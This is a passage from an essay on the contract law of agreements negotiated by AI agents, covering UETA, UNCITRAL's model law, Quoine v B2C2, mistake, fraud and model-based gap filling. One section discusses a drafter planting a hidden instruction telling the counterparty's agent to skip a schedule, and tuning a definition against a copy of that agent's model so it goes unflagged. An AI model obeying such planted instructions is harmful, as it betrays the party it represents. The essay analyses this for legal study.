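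Under this design, both parties know about the arrangement and agree to it. That is one of the conditions for lawyers, and hidden use of the same model on both sides fails it. The common adviser also comes in after the hardest bargaining is over, when the parties are less hostile. But they have to trust it with information they wouldn't give each other, and its proposals can reveal that information even if it never repeats it. If it proposes a clause that covers backups, for example, the host learns that the firm cares about backups and can charge more for them at renewal. The experiment used a one-off sale, so it couldn't test this.

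The parties also have to trust the company behind the adviser. Lina Khan and David Pozen argue that a company can't be loyal to its users while it owes a duty to its shareholders. Andrew Tuch replies that fiduciary law often deals with people who serve several principals. Yang and Nyarko, who summarise this debate, think Khan and Pozen's objection applies less strongly to their system, which serves two people in one deal and doesn't make money from their information. A commercial service would have to make money, and a host with hundreds of contracts would be a more valuable customer than a twelve-person firm.

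The right to refuse a proposal protects a party only if it can tell whether the proposal is worse than the deal it already has. The people in the experiment saw two short agreements side by side, but in the hosting deal, a new clause about backups might conflict with a definition thirty pages earlier. If the firm uses the adviser's model to check the clause, the model may miss the conflict again.

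## How does the law treat a contract that two models negotiated?

If every model misses a conflict, the host and the bookkeeping firm may discover it only after a data breach, when they disagree about who pays. A court would then have to decide whether they have a contract, what it means, and whether a mistake or a trick releases one of them from it. Judges developed most of the relevant rules for people who had read what they signed, or could have. The main case on contracts between two programs involved trading software far simpler than a language model.

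### When no person read the terms

American legislatures settled whether programs can form a contract long before language models existed. Every state except New York has adopted the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), according to *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, a guide by the law firm Proskauer. Section 14 covers electronic agents, which are programs that can act without a person reviewing each step. West Virginia's version, *Automated transaction*, lets two such agents form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" their actions or the resulting terms. Arizona's version, *Automated transaction contracts*, leaves the terms to ordinary contract law. The host and the firm would therefore have a contract even if neither had opened the file, but a judge couldn't use section 14 to decide what Schedule 4 means.

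In July 2024 UNCITRAL, the United Nations body that drafts model rules for international trade, approved its Model Law on Automated Contracting, which it published with a guide for legislators (UNCITRAL, 2025). It has no legal force until a country enacts it. Article 5 bars a court from refusing to enforce a contract solely because no person reviewed it. Article 7 attributes an agent's action to whoever uses the agent for that purpose, unless the parties have agreed on another method. An unexpected result alone does not change this. A firm therefore couldn't disown a bad acceptance by blaming the company that made its agent. It might have a separate claim against that company, which the model law leaves to other rules.

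Article 8, which countries can leave out, softens this. One party may not rely on what the other's agent did if the agent's principal could not reasonably have expected the action and the party relying on it knew, or should have known, that the principal didn't expect it. Suppose the host's agent offers the servers for $500 a month instead of the usual $5,000. A customer who had seen the usual price should realise that something has gone wrong, so the host could probably withdraw.

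Article 8 would help the firm much less with a clause its agent overlooked. Makers of these tools warn that the tools miss clauses, so a court could easily find that the firm should have expected it. The host may not have noticed the oversight either.

Parties can also write their own rules for such cases. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) is a draft set of standard terms for this purpose, but the European Law Institute had not approved the May version.

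### Can a model agree to anything?

Section 14 fits the objective theory of contract, under which courts judge whether people have agreed by what they said and did rather than by what they privately thought. If one model offers 1,000 widgets for $1,000 and another accepts, an observer would see a deal.

Toomey (2026), in *Zombies, AI, and the “Objective” Theory of Contracts*, thinks this result shows that the theory can't be taken literally. Words exchanged by entities without mental states may mean nothing, just as a sentence formed by chance in the clouds would not be a promise. Toomey also sees no reason for the law to enforce a model's output when it is unconnected to what anyone intended. Toomey thinks courts should look at outward signs because they are good evidence of what people really agreed, and because people can lie afterwards about what they were thinking.

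Hoffman, in *Agentic...Zombies?*, largely accepts this account of the theory but thinks the widget example is too easy. In business, people set the agents to work, and suppliers rely on the result when they ship goods. Under the official comment on section 14, the necessary intention comes from "the programming and use of the machine". If courts refused to enforce such contracts, a company could keep its agent's good deals and disown the bad ones. Air Canada tried a similar defence after its chatbot promised a customer a refund that its policy didn't allow, but a Canadian tribunal rejected its argument that the chatbot was a separate legal entity.

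Since the firm's owner wanted servers and told an agent to get them, Hoffman's reply seems convincing for the contract as a whole. Toomey's argument has more force for individual clauses, because the owner may never have formed a view about gross negligence. Hoffman acknowledges that existing doctrine deals poorly with cases where the principal authorised the agent but not the particular transaction.

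The principal's later conduct can settle the matter. Hoffman imagines a purchasing agent that completes 12,000 transactions over a weekend and, because of a configuration error, accepts a clause that makes its principal cover the suppliers' losses. On Monday the company takes delivery and pays the invoices as usual. Under the doctrine of ratification, a company that knowingly keeps the benefits of an unauthorised deal also accepts its terms, including those it never saw. Pleading ignorance may not help if the company chose not to look. A bookkeeping firm that uses the servers for a year before reading Schedule 4 would have a similar problem.

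### A clause that both models missed

A party that signs a contract must normally honour its terms whether or not it read them. Lawyers call this the duty to read, although the only penalty for not reading is being bound by the text. In *The Objective Theories of Contract and the Role of Fault*, Cohen distinguishes four versions of the objective theory and places the duty in the one called "objective as written". According to the abstract on LexBlog, this version presumes that a party is more at fault if it failed to write down what it wanted or to read the other side's draft. Using an AI reviewer doesn't obviously change that, because the party chose the reviewer, as it might have chosen a careless employee.

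The law of mistake provides some exceptions. Suppose the owners of both businesses agreed by email that the liability cap would not apply to stolen backups. The host's agent then used a definition of "Customer Data" that leaves backups out, and the firm's agent didn't notice. Both parties are mistaken about what the document contains, so a court can correct it to match their agreement. American lawyers call this reformation. Courts want clear evidence before they grant it, and the emails would help a lot.

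If neither side thought about backups, a court has no earlier agreement to restore. Courts can also cancel a contract when both parties were wrong about a basic fact, but usually not for a party that bore the risk of the mistake. A firm that knew it hadn't checked the schedules might well have taken that risk.

Both models can also miss a clause when only one party is mistaken. The host may have used the same definition in hundreds of contracts and know exactly what it leaves out. The mistake would then be unilateral, and courts are much less willing to help the mistaken party. American courts may do so if the other side had reason to know of the mistake, or if enforcing the contract would be grossly unfair.

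English law is stricter about letting a mistaken party out of a contract. The Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020) reviews two of the main cases. In *Smith v Hughes* (1871), a racehorse trainer bought new oats and later refused them because he had wanted old ones. The judges held that the seller could enforce the sale even if he knew the buyer was wrong about the oats, unless he also knew the buyer thought the contract itself promised old oats. In a 2008 case, a company settled a shipping claim for the wrong amount because it had the wrong date for the unloading of a ship. The other side noticed and kept quiet, but the settlement stood because the date was not one of its terms.

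The distinction matters for the bookkeeping firm, which was wrong about a term if it believed that Schedule 4 covered backups. If it believed that its agent would have caught any problem, its mistake was about the agent's reliability, which, like the unloading date, was not a term of the contract.

### Thirteen trades in the middle of the night

*Quoine* tested these rules on a deal between two programs. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore and was also the exchange's main market-maker, constantly offering to buy and sell so that other users could trade. On 13 April 2017 it changed some passwords but forgot to update the program that collected prices from other exchanges. That program stopped placing new orders to trade ether for bitcoin. Existing orders gradually ran out, and the alert didn't go off because someone had disabled it.

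By 19 April so few orders remained that the exchange's software wrongly flagged two customers, Pulsar and Yu Tomita, as no longer able to cover the ether they had borrowed. It automatically began buying ether for them at the best price available.

The best price came from B2C2, another trading company. Its software based its prices on other orders, and Maxime Boonen, the director who wrote most of it, had included a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether in case there were too few orders. The market price was about 0.04 bitcoin. In 13 trades, B2C2 sold about 309 ether for 3,092 bitcoin. At the market price, that ether would have cost about 12 bitcoin.

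Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, although its terms described completed orders as irreversible. When B2C2 sued, Quoine argued that the two customers had bought the ether by mistake and that the sales were therefore void.

Nobody at either company knew about the trades when they took place, so the court had to decide whose knowledge counted. The four judges in the majority decided that the best guide to B2C2's state of mind was what its programmer, Boonen, knew and intended, because both programs were deterministic, meaning they always produced the same output from the same input. They considered his knowledge and intentions from when he wrote the software until the trades. Otherwise a company could discover that its program was exploiting someone's mistake and let it run.

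They asked whether Boonen had known, or should have known, that only a mistaken buyer would accept the fallback price, and whether he had set it to profit from such mistakes. The trial judge had found that Boonen mainly wanted to keep the software running and protect B2C2 in unusual conditions, that he thought such a trade unlikely, and that he had not considered in detail how one might happen. The majority accepted these findings.

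They also held that the customers' mistake was the wrong kind. The customers had assumed that the exchange would work properly, which was a belief about the circumstances of the trades, not their terms. An argument that both sides had made the same mistake also failed, because B2C2 had chosen its price deliberately. Quoine had therefore broken its contract, although it won its separate argument that it did not hold the bitcoin in trust for B2C2.

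Jonathan Mance dissented. He thought the majority's approach required Boonen to have foreseen a particular kind of accident, and proposed asking instead what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning what had happened. The answer was easy here, because B2C2 had emailed Quoine at 6:15 the next morning about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". Mance called computers "outworkers, not overlords", and would have allowed the court to reverse the trades, since nobody had shown that this would harm B2C2 or anyone else. The majority replied that the parties had chosen to let their programs trade without a final check, and that the court shouldn't add one afterwards.

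The two approaches would give different results for the $500 hosting contract if both agents closed the deal overnight. Under the majority's test, the host would probably have to honour the price, because nobody at the firm knew about the missing zero or had set up its agent to exploit such errors. Mance would let the host withdraw, because any hosting customer would recognise the error at once. Neither approach would much help a firm that missed the definition of "Customer Data", because a reasonable customer could read that definition and think the host meant it.

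It is also unclear who the programmer is when the agent runs on a language model. The model's developer knows nothing about the deal. The host's knowledge seems more relevant because the host wrote the playbook and gave the agent its task, and the majority did refer to "the person running the algorithm" as well as the programmer. But a model can produce a clause that no instruction called for, and its output can change from one run to the next. UNCITRAL considered a rule that would infer a party's state of mind from the system's design and how the party used it, but ultimately left the question to judges.

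### A clause the drafter planted

Fraud gives the firm a better chance of getting out of the contract, but it generally requires a false or misleading statement. A clause that falsely states that both sides' lawyers have approved the data protection terms would qualify if the host knew it was untrue and the firm relied on it. A hidden instruction for the firm's agent to skip Schedule 4 makes no factual claim, but a court could treat it as active concealment.

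Proving reliance could be difficult if only the agent read the false statement. Section 14 and article 7 treat the agent's actions as the firm's, but they don't clearly do the same for what the agent appeared to believe. Judges would probably find a way to attribute those apparent beliefs to the firm too, because refusing would give drafters a strong incentive to direct their lies at software.

The firm will find it harder to challenge a narrow definition chosen because its model overlooks it, since the definition is visible in the contract and states nothing false. In *Smith v Hughes*, one judge wrote that merely failing to correct a buyer's false impression is not fraud. The firm has a stronger case if its agent asks whether any definition narrows Schedule 4 and the host's agent answers no, because the transcript then records a false statement.

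The law of mistake may also help the firm. The outcome in *Quoine* depended on whether the programmer had set out to profit from other people's mistakes. Boonen had an innocent explanation for his fallback price. The host would struggle to find one if its records showed that it tried twenty definitions on a copy of the firm's model and sent the one the copy failed to flag. The firm would still need to show that it misunderstood what Schedule 4 covered, and that the host knew this. If one party knows that the other understands a term differently, and the other has no idea of this, an American court can also adopt the innocent party's meaning. But the clearer the written definition is, the harder it is for the firm to argue that it reasonably understood something else.

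Both arguments depend on getting the host's records. A firm that has lost $240,000 may not want to spend a large part of that amount suing to find out whether the records exist.

### Reading the text against its drafter

When a clause has two reasonable meanings, courts sometimes choose the one that is worse for the party that wrote it, a rule called *contra proferentem*. The drafter could have written the clause more clearly, and the rule encourages drafters to do so. It matters most for standard forms that the other side had no chance to change. Courts often treat the rule as a last resort when two businesses have negotiated the wording.

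If the host's contract covered "data held on the Services" without defining "data" or "Services", the firm could use the rule to argue that the phrase included backups. The firm couldn't use the rule against the narrow definition, because that definition is unfavourable but not ambiguous.

Identifying the drafter may be easier when agents negotiate. Tracked changes show which side's agent added each word, and under article 7 that agent's edit counts as its principal's. But knowing who drafted a term may mean less. If the host's agent proposes a sentence, the firm's agent rewrites half of it, and both run on the same model, either agent might have written any of those words, and neither principal chose them. Arbel and Hoffman list *contra proferentem* among the doctrines that assume there is a person whose intentions a court can look for.

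The reason for reading ambiguous wording against its drafter still partly applies to a company that supplies the template. The host uses its form with hundreds of customers and can have its agent search for ambiguous wording before sending it out, while the firm sees the form only once. Applying the rule to the template but not to sentences that both agents rewrote would preserve the host's incentive to check its form. But many contracts contain a standard clause that treats both parties as joint drafters, so neither can invoke the rule. If a drafting agent adds this clause out of habit and the reviewing agent accepts it as normal, the firm loses this protection even though neither side asked for the change.

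### Asking a model what the parties would have written

Courts also have to deal with events that a contract doesn't mention. Arbel and Hoffman propose that courts treat a model's prediction of the missing term as evidence. In the dispute over the extra bottles, for example, the manufacturer's lawyer would give a model the whole contract and ask what a clause on the legal effect of the forecast would probably have said. The model might give an 87% probability that the forecast was binding. The lawyer would have to disclose the model, its version, the prompt, the settings and any tools it could use, since a model with internet access might find details of the dispute. The tea company could then run its own query, and the judge could ask a neutral expert to run a third.

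The judge would still decide, and could refuse to consider the prediction if the method didn't suit the gap. Arbel and Hoffman want severe penalties for lawyers who fabricate results. They also want judges who consult a model privately to tell the parties beforehand, and they don't recommend that judges use models to write their rulings.

The parties could settle some of this in advance with what Arbel and Hoffman call a "Choice of Model" clause. It would name the model, the version and the procedure for resolving disputes about missing or ambiguous terms. Contracts already refer to outside authorities, and some name a dictionary. If the clause doesn't specify a version, Arbel and Hoffman think it should cover later ones, so a party that wants the version in use at signing would have to specify it. A clause that names a panel of models also needs a rule for ties. In Arbel and Hoffman's test,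 six models produced no majority answer for eight of the 119 contracts.

They expect such clauses to change how people draft. Once both parties have tested the contract on the named model, more of the gaps they leave will be deliberate, and a court would have to work out why they left them. If both were happy with the model's answer, their silence resembles agreement, and the court can enforce that answer. The case is harder if one party kept quiet about an answer it disliked. Some would still hold that party to the prediction because it signed knowing the risk. Others would turn to older doctrines, such as good faith or a default rule that penalises the party that stayed silent.

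The hosting contract fits this scheme poorly. Arbel and Hoffman mainly have in mind businesses that can bargain over the clause and spread its cost over many deals. They warn that models can make mistakes when a party is new to a trade or doesn't share its usual vocabulary, and they would want such parties to choose the method explicitly. The host's form might include a Choice of Model clause, and a twelve-person firm could sign it without having chosen anything. The host would probably also have tested its form on the named model, and the firm might not know that it could run the same test.

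### Is there a right answer, and is it stable?

James Grimmelmann, Benjamin Sobel and David Stein object that a model's reading of a contract may be plausible, but nobody can check whether it is correct. As Arbel and Hoffman quote them, "there is no accessible source of ground truth for legal meaning".

Arbel and Hoffman designed their hidden-clause test to answer the objection that nobody can ever test a model's reading of a contract. The clause the parties actually wrote provides a correct answer, so the test works well for clauses that exist. Extending it to real gaps requires assuming that the parties would have filled them much as they wrote the rest of the contract. But parties often leave a term out because they disagree about it or never thought of it, and a model that is good at predicting what people wrote may be worse at predicting what they couldn't agree on. The objection therefore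 remains largely intact for the disputes in which courts would most want help.

Jonathan Choi raises a different problem in *Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models Are Unreliable Judges*: a model's legal judgments can change with the wording of the prompt, the method of extracting an answer and the choice of model. Choi tested five legal questions with 2,000 rephrasings each. Arbel and Hoffman used the published results to estimate how often GPT-4.1's verdict would flip. Their estimates were at most 3% for two questions, 2% to 9% for a third, and 28% to 52% and 31% to 47% for the other two.

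All five questions came from hard-fought appeals, and people disagree about such questions too. In a related test on the meaning of everyday words, a typical person's answer was 21 to 23 percentage points from the average human answer, and the models' answers were about as far away. But parties tend to settle disputes with a predictable outcome, so courts will see more of the questions on which the models' answers are unstable. A lawyer can also try hundreds of prompts and disclose only the one that gave the best answer for the client. Requiring lawyers to disclose every attempt, or having the court write the prompt, would deal with this better than requiring them to disclose a single prompt.

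### When every reader expects the usual deal

The risk of misreading a contract grows when similar models write it, review it and later interpret it. Suppose hosting contracts usually leave backups out of the liability exception, but a firm's owner insists on including them and the host's sales manager agrees by phone. Both then tell their agents to finish the data protection terms. The host's agent writes "customer records", the usual phrase, and the firm's agent doesn't flag it. After thieves copy the backups, a court asks a model whether "customer records" includes them. The model answers that it probably doesn't, because such contracts usually exclude backups. The three readings agree, but they may all rest on the same assumption about hosting contracts, and none accounts for the phone call.

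Arbel and Hoffman's test gives a rough idea of the risk. In their sample, about 18 of every 100 terms reversed the usual default. If disputed terms had the same mix, a model with the error rates they found would get about seven of those 18 wrong, and about five of the other 82. The unusual terms would then account for more than half of its errors, and each of those errors would replace an unusual bargain with a usual one. The share of unusual terms could easily be higher in court, since a party with an ordinary contract has less to argue about.

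Contract law gives some weight to what is usual. In the version of the objective theory that Cohen calls "objective as average", the average meaning is the default, and a party that wanted something else should have contracted out of it. This rule is reasonable if the firm never mentioned backups. It is much harder to defend if the owner asked for an unusual term, the other side agreed, and the agents changed it back to the usual one.

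Arbel and Hoffman accept that their method may not work for contracts that agents write. The visible parts of a contract are evidence about the missing parts because people traded one term for another. A model might predict a clause written by another model just as well, but the prediction would no longer be evidence of what any person wanted. They suggest that courts may have to look at the principals' instructions instead, which would make the prompt "the new parol evidence". Parol evidence is evidence from outside the written contract.

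The two sides' instructions would help most when they match. If the host's playbook allowed cover for backups and the firm asked for it in its prompt, a court would have good evidence that the final text was a shared mistake. An instruction that only one side saw is much weaker evidence, because under the objective theory the other side isn't bound by wishes it had no way of knowing about. Companies may also lose these records, or disagree about which of them belong to the contract. Hoffman describes a dispute in which lawyers find a set of published terms, a list of negotiated changes, two agents' logs and a platform's settings, with no accepted way to decide which is the final agreement.

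Naming a different model to interpret the contract would help only a little, since models from different developers often make the same mistakes. The firm could more easily protect itself by marking the unusual term as deliberate, with a sentence in Schedule 4 stating that the exception covers backups even though hosting contracts usually exclude them. A model or a judge would then have to contradict the text to read the exception in the usual way.
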